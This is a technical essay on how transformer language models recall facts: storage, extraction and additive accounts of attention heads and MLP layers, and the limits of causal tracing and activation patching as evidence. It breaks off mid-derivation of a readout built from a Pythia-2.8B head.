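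It is unclear how typical this is, because a few extreme cases can dominate an average rank. If nine attributes had rank 5 and one had rank 10,000, the average would be 1,004.5, even though copying would come close to explaining nine of the ten. The result is also somewhat at odds with the attributes rate, which considers only the top 50 tokens. An attribute ranked near 1,000 isn't one of the tokens that make the subject look enriched.

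The attention layer may also select the attribute without containing any facts, if the subject's state holds the attribute in a form that vocabulary projection doesn't detect. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a theoretical transformer that can do this without any MLP. In this transformer, each subject's vector contains a separate block for each relation. For the Space Needle, one block might hold the city, another the architect and a third the opening year.

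The model has one head per relation. The city head reads the subject only for prompts about the subject's city, and its output-value map picks out the city block and passes it on. These heads would produce extraction events for every landmark, but their weights would contain no information about any particular landmark. The rank result is therefore evidence against heads simply copying the whole state, but it doesn't show whether they select the attribute or supply it.

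Geva and colleagues also tested whether the heads need an enriched subject. In the input to GPT-2 XL's attention layers, they replaced the subject tokens' current hidden states with those from an earlier layer: 0 (the embeddings), 1, 5, 10 or 20. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%, so the heads cannot always find the attribute from the subject's name alone.

Outdated states for the other tokens did less harm, and most of the necessary processing of these tokens happened in the first layer. The extraction rate was only 0.05 with their raw embeddings, but 0.59 with their states after one layer. The relation's words seem to need much less processing than the subject does.

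### "Knowledge" heads

Enrichment is clearly useful, but many extraction events survived without most of it. One possible reason is that some heads contain subject-attribute pairs in their own weights. To look for such pairs, Geva and colleagues computed a table of scores for each head:

G = Eᵀ W_VO E

Here E contains the embeddings of all tokens and W_VO is the head's output-value map. The entry for "iPod" and "Apple" is an estimate of how strongly the head would promote "Apple" if its input were the embedding of "iPod". For each extraction event, Geva and colleagues checked whether the attribute was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for any token in the subject's name.

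In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head passed this test. (The 30.2% matches the extraction rate without the subject only by coincidence.) In GPT-2 XL the pairs were spread over 150 of the 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the attribute in at least 10% of queries, and their weights contained hundreds of pairs, such as "Korea" with "Seoul".

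Some of these pairs are not facts. One of the seven heads pairs "Sven" with "Swedish". Another head supplied "Amsterdam" for the theologian Philippus van Limborch because of the token "van", which is common in Dutch surnames. Such a pair can give the right answer without any knowledge of the person, like the shortcuts that Saynova and colleagues identified.

The search also found no matching head in most extraction events. It may have missed some because it uses the embeddings of the name's separate tokens, while a head in layer 30 reads a hidden state that 29 earlier layers have changed. A head that produces "Seattle" from an enriched Space Needle representation might not produce it from the embeddings of "Need" or "le". For the same reason, a pair found in the weights may play no part in an actual prediction.

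In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used only the weights of six models to score how strongly each attention head implements each of 20 relations. They then compared these scores with the heads' outputs when the models ran. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation for countries and their capitals was 0.85. They also removed the highest-scoring heads for this relation from Pythia 12B, up to 150 at a time. Accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to 0%, while accuracy on other relations stayed at about 90%. When they removed random heads instead, accuracy on capitals was 95%.

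For capitals, then, the heads whose weights encode the pairs are heads the model depends on. The correlation is weaker for less regular facts. For products and the companies that make them (such as "iPod" and "Apple"), it was below 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing heads also often had a smaller effect in the Llama models than in Pythia 12B. Like other vocabulary projections, Elhelo and Geva's method is less reliable in early layers, so it may miss heads there.

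Summaries of factual recall can leave out the pairs in the heads' own weights. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes the last step as attention retrieving the attribute from MLP layers, which is closer to what Meng and colleagues proposed.

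## The additive view: several partial contributions sum to the answer

In both the storage view and the extraction view, the attribute reaches the final position from the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda argue in *Summing Up the Facts* that this is only part of how a model produces its answer. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, a larger relative of Pythia-1B, and found that several groups of components each raised the right answer's score somewhat, often while raising the scores of many wrong answers too. The right answer won because it gained from all of these groups, while most wrong answers gained from only some.

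"Summing Up the Facts" calls a computation additive if several components directly raise the right answer's score, they differ in which other answers they raise, and their sum favours the right answer more than any of them does alone. Its example is a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit could add a point if the number is even, another could add a point if it is a multiple of 3, and the model could answer yes whenever the total exceeds 1.5, without any part of it containing a list of the multiples of 6.

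### Direct logit attribution

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the same exponential formula that attention heads use for their weights. The logit of "basketball" is the dot product of the last hidden state at the final position with a vector for "basketball" from the output matrix. Since that hidden state is a sum, the logit is one too:

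logit = embedding's contribution + attention heads' contributions + MLP layers' contributions

Direct logit attribution calculates a single term of this sum, such as the contribution of one head. (The model rescales the hidden state before this step, so the calculation applies the same scaling to every term.)

Chughtai and colleagues extended the method by splitting each head's term further. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so each of those tokens has its own contribution:

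contribution from a token = attention weight × (output-value map applied to the token's state) · (vector for "basketball")

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 in layer 22 adds about 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" from the subject's tokens and 1.03 from the relation's tokens. The head's total alone would not show that it draws on both.

The method credits a component only for what it writes directly at the final position. The MLP layers at the last subject token write to a different hidden state, so they receive no credit, however much the later heads depend on them. The results therefore aren't evidence against subject enrichment, which Chughtai and colleagues take as their starting point. The split also shows only which tokens a head read from, and some of the information at the word "sport" may have come from "Jordan" in an earlier layer.

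### Subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and MLP layers

Chughtai and colleagues classify each head by how much it adds to the right answer from the subject and from the relation, averaged over all prompts with the same relation. They call it a subject head if the subject's contribution is more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head otherwise. For example, a head that adds 0.60 from the subject and 0.03 from the relation (invented figures) has a ratio of 20, so it is a subject head. They admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. A head can also change type from one relation to another.

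The MLP layers at the final position are the fourth contributor. The table shows each group's share of the correct answer's logit over the whole dataset, leaving out several components that lowered the logit.

| Contributor | What it mostly raises | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Particular attributes of the subject | 18% |
| Relation heads | Many attributes that fit the relation | 24% |
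| Mixed heads | Both, with an advantage for the right answer | 27% |
| MLP layers at the final position | Many attributes that fit the relation | 30% |

Relation heads and MLP layers mainly supply candidate answers. When the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's sport, the most important relation head raises the scores of "soccer", "tennis" and "football", but also "roles" and "violin", since people play those too. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the MLP layers together most strongly raise the scores of beginnings of country names such as "Niger", "Georgia" and "Zimbabwe". They also raise the score of "France", but give it no advantage over other countries.

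Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads ignore the subject by swapping the outputs of the top five such heads between prompts about different people or places. Performance did not fall on average for sports, but one of their two measures fell slightly for countries.

They also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits. For sports, the average loss (the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability) rose by 17% without the subject heads and by 483% without the MLP layers. The second increase is roughly equivalent to the probability falling from 51% to 2%. The order of importance varied a lot. For questions about a food's main nutrient, removing the relation heads raised the loss by only 11%, while removing the subject heads raised it by 191%.

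These figures come from only 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. Chughtai and colleagues needed facts that the model knew, with unambiguous answers, which left them mostly with sports, countries, cities and similar categories. Such relations have short lists of common answers, so a head or an MLP layer can raise all the candidates at once relatively easily. That would be harder for "is married to", where almost any name could be the answer. The shares in the table may therefore overstate how much the relation contributes to factual recall in general.

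### How a sum can put "basketball" first

Suppose that there are only three possible answers, with these invented logits:

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| basketball | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| football | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The subject's contributions are largest for "Chicago", where Jordan played for most of his career. The relation's contributions are largest for "football", perhaps because it is the more common word. "Basketball" would come second on either column alone, with a probability of 27%, but it comes first when the two are added, with a probability of 91%.

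Small pushes towards wrong answers do little harm here, because the exponential formula turns a three-point lead into a probability ratio of about 20 to 1. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is one reason training might produce additive mechanisms. They also speculate that a model can combine several simple circuits more easily than it can build one long chain of steps.

The example also shows how a causal trace can give a wrong impression of the size of a contribution. If noise on Jordan's name removes the subject column, the probability of "basketball" falls from 91% to 27%, and restoring that column returns it to 91%. The restoration effect is 64 percentage points, even though the subject supplies only half of the winning logit. The trace doesn't measure the relation's half because the noise didn't change it.

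### Attributes that the prompt did not request

When the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject heads in Pythia-2.8B still added substantially to the logit of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. Head 17 in layer 22, for example, extracted basketball but no other sport, and attended strongly to Jordan's name whatever fact about him was needed to complete the prompt.

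In the invented example, the subject column could stay the same for the country question. The relation column would now favour countries, so "basketball" would remain at 4 and lose to any country supported by both columns.

The additive view changes the last step of the extraction view, in which the relation's query picks one attribute from the subject's hidden state. In Pythia-2.8B, much of the subject's information reaches the final token regardless of the relation in the prompt, and the model selects the answer by adding the relation's contributions to that information. The additive view also supplements the storage view by explaining how the model chooses among a subject's properties.

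The data behind the additive and extraction views differ less than they appear to, because a subject head and a relation head in the same layer could together produce one of the extraction events that Geva and colleagues counted.

Chughtai and colleagues also point to wrong answers that rank highly. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, "France" came first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. This fits a sum in which some contributions raise attributes of the tower and others raise names of countries. But "Paris" is so closely associated with "France" that a head might raise both even if it responded only to the request for a country. Less closely related attributes ranked lower, such as "football", which was only 338th when the prompt asked for England's capital. The basketball head is better evidence, because there is no obvious reason for a country prompt to raise a sport.

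*InversionView* reached a similar result with a different method, searching for other inputs that would give a head nearly the same activation. The 25 heads it examined tended to move the subject's best-known attribute, whether or not the prompt was about that attribute. Occasionally, different heads moved different attributes of the same subject.

### How far the relation steers attention

A defender of the extraction view can reply that the relation could still affect how much subject heads contribute, without changing what they extract. Each head's contribution is scaled by its attention weight, which depends on the hidden state at the final position, and by the upper layers that state contains the relation.

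Chughtai and colleagues did find this in head 2 of layer 17, which extracts facts about countries and attended more strongly to Jordan's name when the prompt asked for a country or city. But they considered the mechanism relatively unimportant because they found only a handful of cases, all involving countries. They had initially hoped to find heads that combine differently for different relations, and concluded that Pythia-2.8B made too little use of the relation in this way. Other subject heads, however, also varied their attention in ways the researchers could not interpret, so the relation may have more influence than the clear cases suggest.

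Newer work gives steering a larger role. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) used prompts that specify a year to study facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. In four open-weight models, the relation changed how much different heads read from the last subject token. The information that the relation-sensitive heads read there was important for the correct prediction.

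The same experiments also support the additive view. The year influenced the answer through the subject's hidden state. The final position also read the year directly, and the MLP layers there turned it into a preference for the right answer. Most queries used both routes, and their contributions added up. Steering and addition are therefore compatible, because the relation can adjust what heads read from the subject and the model can still add the result to other evidence.

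*Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that one group of heads mattered most for the language of a book and another for the classification of an animal. This doesn't settle how much the relation steers which heads are active. The relation could activate the right heads, but both groups could equally be active all the time, since a head that writes languages will appear important only when the answer is a language.

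The paper's multilingual results are harder to reconcile with heads that always respond to a subject. Removing the important English heads had almost no effect on non-English prompts that the model answered wrongly, but adding examples in the prompt's language made the model use those heads again. The rest of the prompt evidently affects these heads, although here the language changes rather than the relation.

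The relation's information is at least separable from the subject's. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* reports that Wang and colleagues (2024) isolated it at the final token and transplanted it into other prompts. This fits both accounts, because the transplanted information might act as a query to the subject, directly promote a class of answers, or do both.

### Subject information at the relation's tokens

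The two sources are not fully separate even in Pythia-2.8B. What mixed heads read from the relation's tokens often favours the right answer, apparently because earlier layers have already copied some information about the subject to those tokens. To test this, Chughtai and colleagues blocked the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject and checked how the right answer ranked in the heads' relation contributions.

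The right answer's rank fell in 11 of 18 combinations of head and prompt, rose in three and stayed the same in four. Almost all of the average fall of 167 places comes from one head that already ranked the right answer below 22,000th before the intervention. The experiment supports some copying, although the effect was uneven.

In the larger Pythia-6.9B, copying seemed to matter more. Head 6 in layer 26 attended only to the relation, yet it extracted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked the relation tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted much the same sports for every player. It remained the most important relation head for many sports prompts.

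In this case, an earlier head brings some of the information about Jordan to the relation's tokens, and the relation head then passes on the result, so the model does more than add a fixed list of sports to that information. Chughtai and colleagues also found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B for the two relations they checked, but they expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

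### Causal tracing with noise on the relation

If the relation supplies its own candidate answers, adding noise to its tokens should also damage recall. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,000 facts with noise on the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. Restoring activations helped almost only at the last relation token, which is also the final position in these prompts. Averaged over the layers, the restoration effect there was 2.23% in GPT-2 XL and 3.15% in GPT-J, compared with at most 0.06% at any other token. In Llama-2 7B, the effect at the last relation token was only 0.06%, so the evidence for that model is much weaker.

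The important MLP layers stretched from the early layers to well past the middle, which suggests that the model gradually builds up information about the relation over many layers. This range is more informative than the location of the peak, which is unsurprising because the prediction comes from the final position.

Liu and colleagues then applied the attributes rate to relations. They measured it at the final position, using a candidate set of 200 possible attributes for each relation from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In GPT-2 XL, the rate rose until about layer 36 of 48 and then levelled off. Cancelling MLP outputs reduced it much more than cancelling attention outputs. For a prompt asking for the native language of Evan Dimas Darmono, an Indonesian footballer, the ten top-ranked tokens at layer 35 included "English", "Arabic", "Spanish" and "Hindi", but not "Indonesian".

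This agrees well with the relation heads and MLP layers in Pythia-2.8B. Liu and colleagues go further and conclude that the model extracts the answer from the attributes it has accumulated for the relation. They base this partly on a rank correlation of 0.97 in GPT-2 XL between that accumulation and the rise of the right answer. But both quantities tend to increase from layer to layer, so they would correlate even if the right answer rose mainly because of information from the subject. The list of languages explains why the model answers with a language, but information about the footballer still has to determine which one.

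### Two converging routes in an attribution graph

More recent tools divide a model's activations into features, which are directions that usually respond to a recognisable topic. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) used such tools to examine the same Michael Jordan prompt in an 18-layer model. At "Jordan" in layer 9, the feature with the most influence on the choice between "basketball" and "golf" responded to words like "layup" and "point guard".

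The output-value maps of many later heads turned this feature into a higher logit for "basketball". The same heads mapped a baseball feature to baseball words and a tennis feature to tennis words. Anthropic likens them to subject heads but calls the results preliminary. The calculation shows what each head would write if it attended to the feature, but not whether its attention depends on the question.

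Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another and the final logits. Researchers began applying them to this prompt in 2025. In an 18-layer model that gave "basketball" a probability of 65%, the graph shows the same two converging routes. One runs from "plays" and "sport" through features for naming a sport, and raises "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other runs from Jordan's name through basketball features, and raises "basketball" while lowering "football". Some features for Jordan and for sport also affect the answer directly through attention heads.

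Suppressing either the sport features or the Michael Jordan features strongly affected the logit of "basketball" but had less effect on the other group of features. This is good evidence for two partly independent routes. It is weaker evidence against steering, because both the graph and the suppression experiments hold the model's attention patterns fixed. If the word "sport" normally makes certain heads attend more strongly to "Jordan", suppressing the sport features would leave that extra attention in place.

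## Whether restoration effects can tell a computing component from a carrier

In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token brought back much of the lost probability, and freezing those outputs removed the effect of earlier hidden states. Three imaginary networks, simple enough to understand completely, help show what we can conclude from this pattern. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", all three assign "basketball" a probability of 0.9 in the clean run and 0.1 when noise scrambles the name, but each stores the fact in different weights.

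### Three networks with the same behaviour

In each network, an early attention head combines "Michael" with "Jordan" at the last subject token. An MLP layer follows, and a later head reads from that token and writes to the final position.

- Network S (storage): the MLP at "Jordan" turns the name into the attribute, basketball, and the later head copies it.
- Network E (extraction): the MLP at "Jordan" turns the name into a code that identifies this person and has nothing to do with sport. The later head's output-value map turns the code into basketball.
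- Network R (relay): the MLP at "Jordan" writes nothing. The later head copies the name, and another MLP at the final position turns it into basketball.

Network E needs its first MLP even though the sports aren't stored there. The later head's output-value map is linear, so if it were applied directly to the name, it could only add the contribution of "Michael" to that of "Jordan". The MLP is nonlinear, so it can respond to the combination and distinguish Michael Jordan from Michael Phelps and Jordan Spieth.

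The table shows the restoration effects at "Jordan". The largest possible effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

| What the experiment restores | S | E | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state after the MLP | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MLP output only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hidden state before the MLP | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hidden state before the MLP, with the MLP output frozen at its corrupted value | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Restoring the hidden state after the MLP recovers the answer in every network, because that state contains the sport, the code or the name, whichever the later head uses. Restoring only the MLP output does nothing in network R, where that output is empty. Freezing the MLP output (the severing test) does no harm there either, because the later head reads the name directly.

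GPT-2 XL behaved like S and E, so the published pattern is evidence against pure relay, as Meng and colleagues concluded. But the columns for S and E are identical, so the pattern cannot distinguish between them. These layers may produce the attribute, making the later head a carrier, as in S, or they may produce only a code for the subject, making the later head a computing component, as in E.

Running more traces would not help. Let k_J and k_B be the patterns of neuron activity that Michael Jordan and David Beckham produce in the MLP, W₂ the MLP's second matrix, and M the later head's output-value map. In network S, M copies sports unchanged and

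W₂ = v_basketball k_Jᵀ + v_soccer k_Bᵀ

In network E, with c_J and c_B as the two players' codes,

W₂ = c_J k_Jᵀ + c_B k_Bᵀ

M = v_basketball c_Jᵀ + v_soccer c_Bᵀ

If the codes have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the two matrices gives

M W₂ = v_basketball k_Jᵀ + v_soccer k_Bᵀ

This is the same as W₂ in network S. The later head writes the same vector at the final position in both networks, whatever the MLP's neurons do. A researcher who copies MLP activations from one run into another and checks only the answer will therefore get identical results from S and E.

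More selective versions of the method have the same limit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe path patching, which lets a restored activation affect only one chosen downstream component. Path patching could confirm that the MLP at "Jordan" acts through the later head, but this is true of both S and E.

### Misleading content from a frozen MLP

The evidence against relay rests partly on severing, which replaces the MLP layers' outputs with those they produced for a scrambled name. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing an activation can harm a prediction. The replacement deletes information that later components need, and it can insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The model may then treat the prompt as if it concerned something else, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

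To separate the two, Li and Janson replace an activation with a constant, trained to do as little damage as possible. A constant contains no information about the prompt, so any additional damage from another uninformative replacement must come from spoofing. They tested this in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end in "John". For the median component, the best constant did only 17.7% as much damage as a value from another random prompt, so most of that component's apparent importance was due to misleading content in the replacement.

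This problem could make a relay network look as if it used its MLP. Suppose that "basketball" and "soccer" are the only possible answers, and that the MLP at "Jordan" in network R still writes nothing for real names but promotes "soccer" when its input is noisy. A clean name gives "basketball" a logit lead of 2.2, a noisy name gives neither sport a lead, and the MLP's response to noise gives "soccer" a lead of 2.2 (all invented figures). The probability of "basketball" is still 0.9 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run.

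If we restore the name but freeze the MLP, the name's lead and the MLP's push towards "soccer" cancel out, so the probability is 0.5 and the restoration effect falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If we restore only the MLP output, the push towards "soccer" disappears and the probability is again 0.5. The MLP therefore appears to have an effect of 0.4, even though it never helps the network recall the sport.

However, removing misleading content can raise the right answer's probability only as far as the rest of the prompt supports it. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the best window of MLP outputs for each prompt nearly recovered the clean probability. If this had only removed misleading content, the probability would still have been spread over many cities, companies or languages. So spoofing may exaggerate the role of the MLP layers, but it probably doesn't account for the whole effect. Freezing the MLP layers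 at one of Li and Janson's constants would be a cleaner version of the severing test.

### Noise or another subject

Adding noise to the subject's name raises a similar problem, because the model never saw such embeddings in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding noise with swapping in another real subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The comparison used 145 pairs of prompts from the original datasets, matched in length but with different answers. GPT-2 XL gave the right token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts.

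Restoring five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but not with replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on the window size. If the same factor applied to the original 1,000 facts, the MLP effect would fall from 6.6 percentage points to about 1 to 3. This comparison is rough because replacing the subject also changes the total effect.

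Even a small MLP effect is hard to explain in network R, where it should be exactly 0. But if the effect is small, the MLP layers in any one window may account for much less of the recall than the original trace suggests. The gap may arise because, in a prompt about the Colosseum, the layers outside the restored window still write coherent information that favours "Rome", while scrambled names may provide weaker competition.

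For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda found the reverse. Replacement produced a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. They recommend replacement where possible because it keeps the model's inputs realistic, but they do not conclude that the noise results are illusory.

Their best evidence that noise disturbs the model comes from completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In clean runs of GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the answer directed 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise on the second "John", they directed 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. When the researchers instead replaced that "John" with "Mary", the heads kept their normal pattern, with the names' roles swapped.

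The researchers then restored the heads that normally guide this attention. After replacement, restoring them fully recovered the logit difference between the two names (1.04 times the clean value), but after noise it recovered only 0.49 times the clean value. Noise therefore made restoration less effective here, whereas it made the MLP effects larger in factual recall. The bias is hard to correct for because even its direction depends on the task.

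*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions, not just Gaussian noise, often push a model's activations outside their natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and the patched activations. The strong noise in causal tracing makes that distance large.

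Li and Janson also traced GPT-2 XL without noise, by replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant. On their test prompts, the probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. With the constant, the effect of restoring attention at the final position was more concentrated. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. These results strengthen the evidence that late attention matters for recall, on which the storage and extraction views agree, but they do not cover the MLP layers.

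The measure of success matters as well. Instead of the probability of the right answer, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, for example the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They added up the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the tokens in the middle of the name:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
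| Replacement subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the metric, the middle subject tokens had the larger total effect. A probability barely changes until the answer's logit comes close to those of its competitors, so it can hide small contributions from the middle of the name. The last subject token is important by either measure, but the focus on it is partly due to the use of probabilities.

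### Windows of layers

Zhang and Nanda also tested whether restoring several MLP layers at once exaggerates their effect. They restored each layer separately, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect in probabilities, as in the original trace, the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

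One possible explanation is that restoring a whole window prevents corrupted information from passing between the MLP layers inside it. Another is that the layers together perform a computation that none of them can perform alone.

Some of the difference could come from the probability scale. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one trails by 3 logits in the corrupted run, which gives it a probability of 0.05. Two MLP layers each add 2 logits independently. Restoring either one raises the probability to 0.27, a gain of 0.22, while restoring both raises it to 0.73, a gain of 0.68. The joint gain is about 1.5 times the sum of the separate gains, even though the layers don't interact. The scale can't be the whole explanation, however, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a peak at least 20% higher for joint restoration across their metrics, including the logit difference.

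A wide window also makes S and E harder to separate. In a window of ten layers, the first few could produce a code for Michael Jordan and the last few could turn it into basketball. The attribute would then come from MLP layers at the last subject token, as in S, but from only some of the layers in the window. Or all ten could build up a more detailed code, as in E. The combined restoration effect could be the same in both cases. Zhang and Nanda recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

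### Sufficient and necessary components

Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show why a component can be sufficient to restore an answer without being necessary for it, or necessary without being sufficient. The first circuit needs both A and B, so restoring either one alone does nothing, but damaging either one breaks the circuit. The second needs only A or B, so restoring either one recovers the answer, but damaging either one alone does no harm.

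Both situations can arise in factual recall. The embedding of "Michael" or "Jordan" can't identify the player while the other is still noisy, so restoring only one has little effect. A network could also contain the routes of both S and R. Restoring the MLP output at "Jordan" would then recover the answer, but if that MLP were disabled in a clean run, the other route would still supply the answer.

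The severing result is some evidence against a strong second route of this kind in GPT-2 XL, unless freezing the outputs also suppressed the relayed answer.

Tests that remove a component instead of restoring it are also hard to interpret, because models compensate for damage. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, backup components in the Hydra effect work made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 2.0 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. A component can therefore matter a lot in normal operation even if removing it has little effect, particularly if retrieval is as redundant and distributed as Hochman and colleagues conclude.

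Joshi and colleagues add that whether a component is necessary depends on what would have happened for a particular prompt without it, and therefore also on what the researcher holds fixed. They support testing in both directions as a practical step towards establishing necessity.

*Position* (2026), a paper on unstated assumptions in interpretability, notes that even sufficiency tells us about the normal computation only if the patch does not activate a parallel circuit that is otherwise dormant. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation vector can activate such a circuit, although Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is in practice. Even if we resolved these problems and found the MLP at "Jordan" both sufficient and necessary, we would still not know whether it writes a sport or a code, because it is sufficient and necessary in both S and E.

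### A transplant with three possible answers

An experiment is useful here only if S and E predict different results. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) constructs one for small networks whose modules exchange messages. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. When the question is where the football is, the first module could send the holder's name for the second to look up, or it could send the location itself.

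He and Wu take a message from a second input, chosen so that each possibility leads to a different answer:

1. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital.
2. In the second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.
3. The researchers insert the first module's message from the second input into the run on the original input.

If the receiving module does not use the message, the output is still "room". If the message contains the location, the output is "kitchen". If the message contains Bill's name, the receiver looks him up in its own memory and outputs "hospital".

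The test used two networks with the same architecture but different training data. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly and failed without the message channel. A standard patch, for which "kitchen" and "hospital" would be the same place, gave identical results for both networks. The transplant with three possible answers separated them almost perfectly: one network gave the location from the second input in 511 of 512 cases, and the other gave the combined answer in all 512.

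The method also detected a channel that seemed nearly unnecessary. In two networks with a second route between the modules, disabling the main channel lost only 22 of 512 answers in one network and 6 in the other. Transplanting a message through that channel still changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined one, compared with 3 and 2 for matched noise.

These networks read their facts from the input, so different runs can have different facts. A language model's facts are in its weights, which are the same in every run. If we replace Jordan's hidden state with Beckham's, the answer becomes "soccer" in both S and E. To get a third answer, we would need a second model that has learned, say, that Beckham plays golf.

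We could then insert the first model's state for Beckham into the second model, after the MLP at the last subject token. If the second model answers "soccer", the state already contained the sport, as in S. If it answers "golf", the sport came from the second model's later weights, as in E. Both models would have to encode information the same way, so they would need to share most of their training, like the pairs that Sun and colleagues used for weight patching. Even then, further training might store the golf fact in different weights from the original soccer fact, which would make the result misleading.

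### A readout fitted on other subjects

A more direct test is to read the attribute from the subject's hidden state with a readout fitted without that subject. For example, we could collect the hidden states h of many athletes other than Michael Jordan and fit a direction w so that w · h is positive for basketball players and negative for soccer players. We would then apply w to Jordan's state.

In network S, all basketball players have the same vector, v_basketball, in their states after the MLP. The fitted direction points towards it, so the readout also works for Jordan. In network E, each player has a separate code. If the codes are at right angles, one direction that classifies all the examples correctly is

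w = sum of the basketball players' codes − sum of the soccer players' codes

Each basketball player in the examples gets a score of 1 and each soccer player a score of −1. Jordan's code is at right angles to all of theirs, so he gets 0, which favors neither sport. If the examples had included Jordan, w would have contained his code and classified him correctly in both networks. The readout would then have learned the same pairing of code and sport that network E has in its output-value map. An ordinary probe trained on the subject therefore can't distinguish S from E.

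The readout should be linear because the output-value map is linear. A more powerful readout, such as the later layers that *Patchscopes* uses, could perform computation that other components perform in the model.

Real hidden states are harder to interpret than the codes in network E. A state that describes Jordan as an NBA player from Chicago contains enough information for a readout fitted on other players to infer basketball, even if the model itself makes that inference in an attention head. The test is therefore more informative for attributes that cannot be inferred from the rest of the description, such as a person's year of birth. The names in the examples also should not share features that predict the attribute, since a readout could otherwise learn that people called "Sven" are often Swedish.

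A failed readout could mean that the state lacks the attribute or that a linear readout cannot detect it. Applying the same method to the final position after the model has produced the answer would help show whether the method works for that attribute.

A successful readout supports storage in the MLP layers only if it passes two more checks. It should fail on the hidden state before those layers, because success there would mean the attribute was already available in their input. Removing the direction the readout found should also lower the probability of the right answer, which would show that later components use the attribute in that form.

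## Which weights turn the subject into its attribute

The closest thing to such a readout test in a pretrained model comes from Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah of Google DeepMind, whose December 2023 study examined how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays.

### From an athlete's name to a sport

Each prompt began with a completed example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by a line about another athlete that stopped just before the sport. The other athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football, so the golf example favoured none of the three answers. The researchers started with a larger list and kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Without this threshold, the sample would have included many athletes whose sport the model got right by chance, since a random choice among three sports is right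 a third of the time.

Athletes suit the question because a first name or surname alone rarely determines the sport. The model should link Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball without linking every Michael Duncan to it.

Working backwards from the answer, the researchers replaced the output of each attention head and MLP layer at the final position with its output on a prompt about an athlete in another sport. They made this change only along the direct path to the logits. A few heads had large effects, and they mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. Since the effects were direct, no later component had to turn these heads' outputs into a sport.

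The most important head was head 20 in layer 16. At the final position, it reads the name's last token and raises the logit of the right sport. At the name's last token, it also reads that token's own hidden state and writes the result back. The next five most important heads take much of their input from this result. Another head in this group, head 17 in layer 22, mattered mainly for basketball players. In "Summing Up the Facts", the same head extracted "basketball" even when the prompt asked for Jordan's country.

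The researchers then built a readout from head 20's weights. If h is the hidden state at the last name token, M is the head's output-value map and u is the output matrix's vector for "basketball", then

score for basketball = u · (M h) = (Mᵀ u) · h

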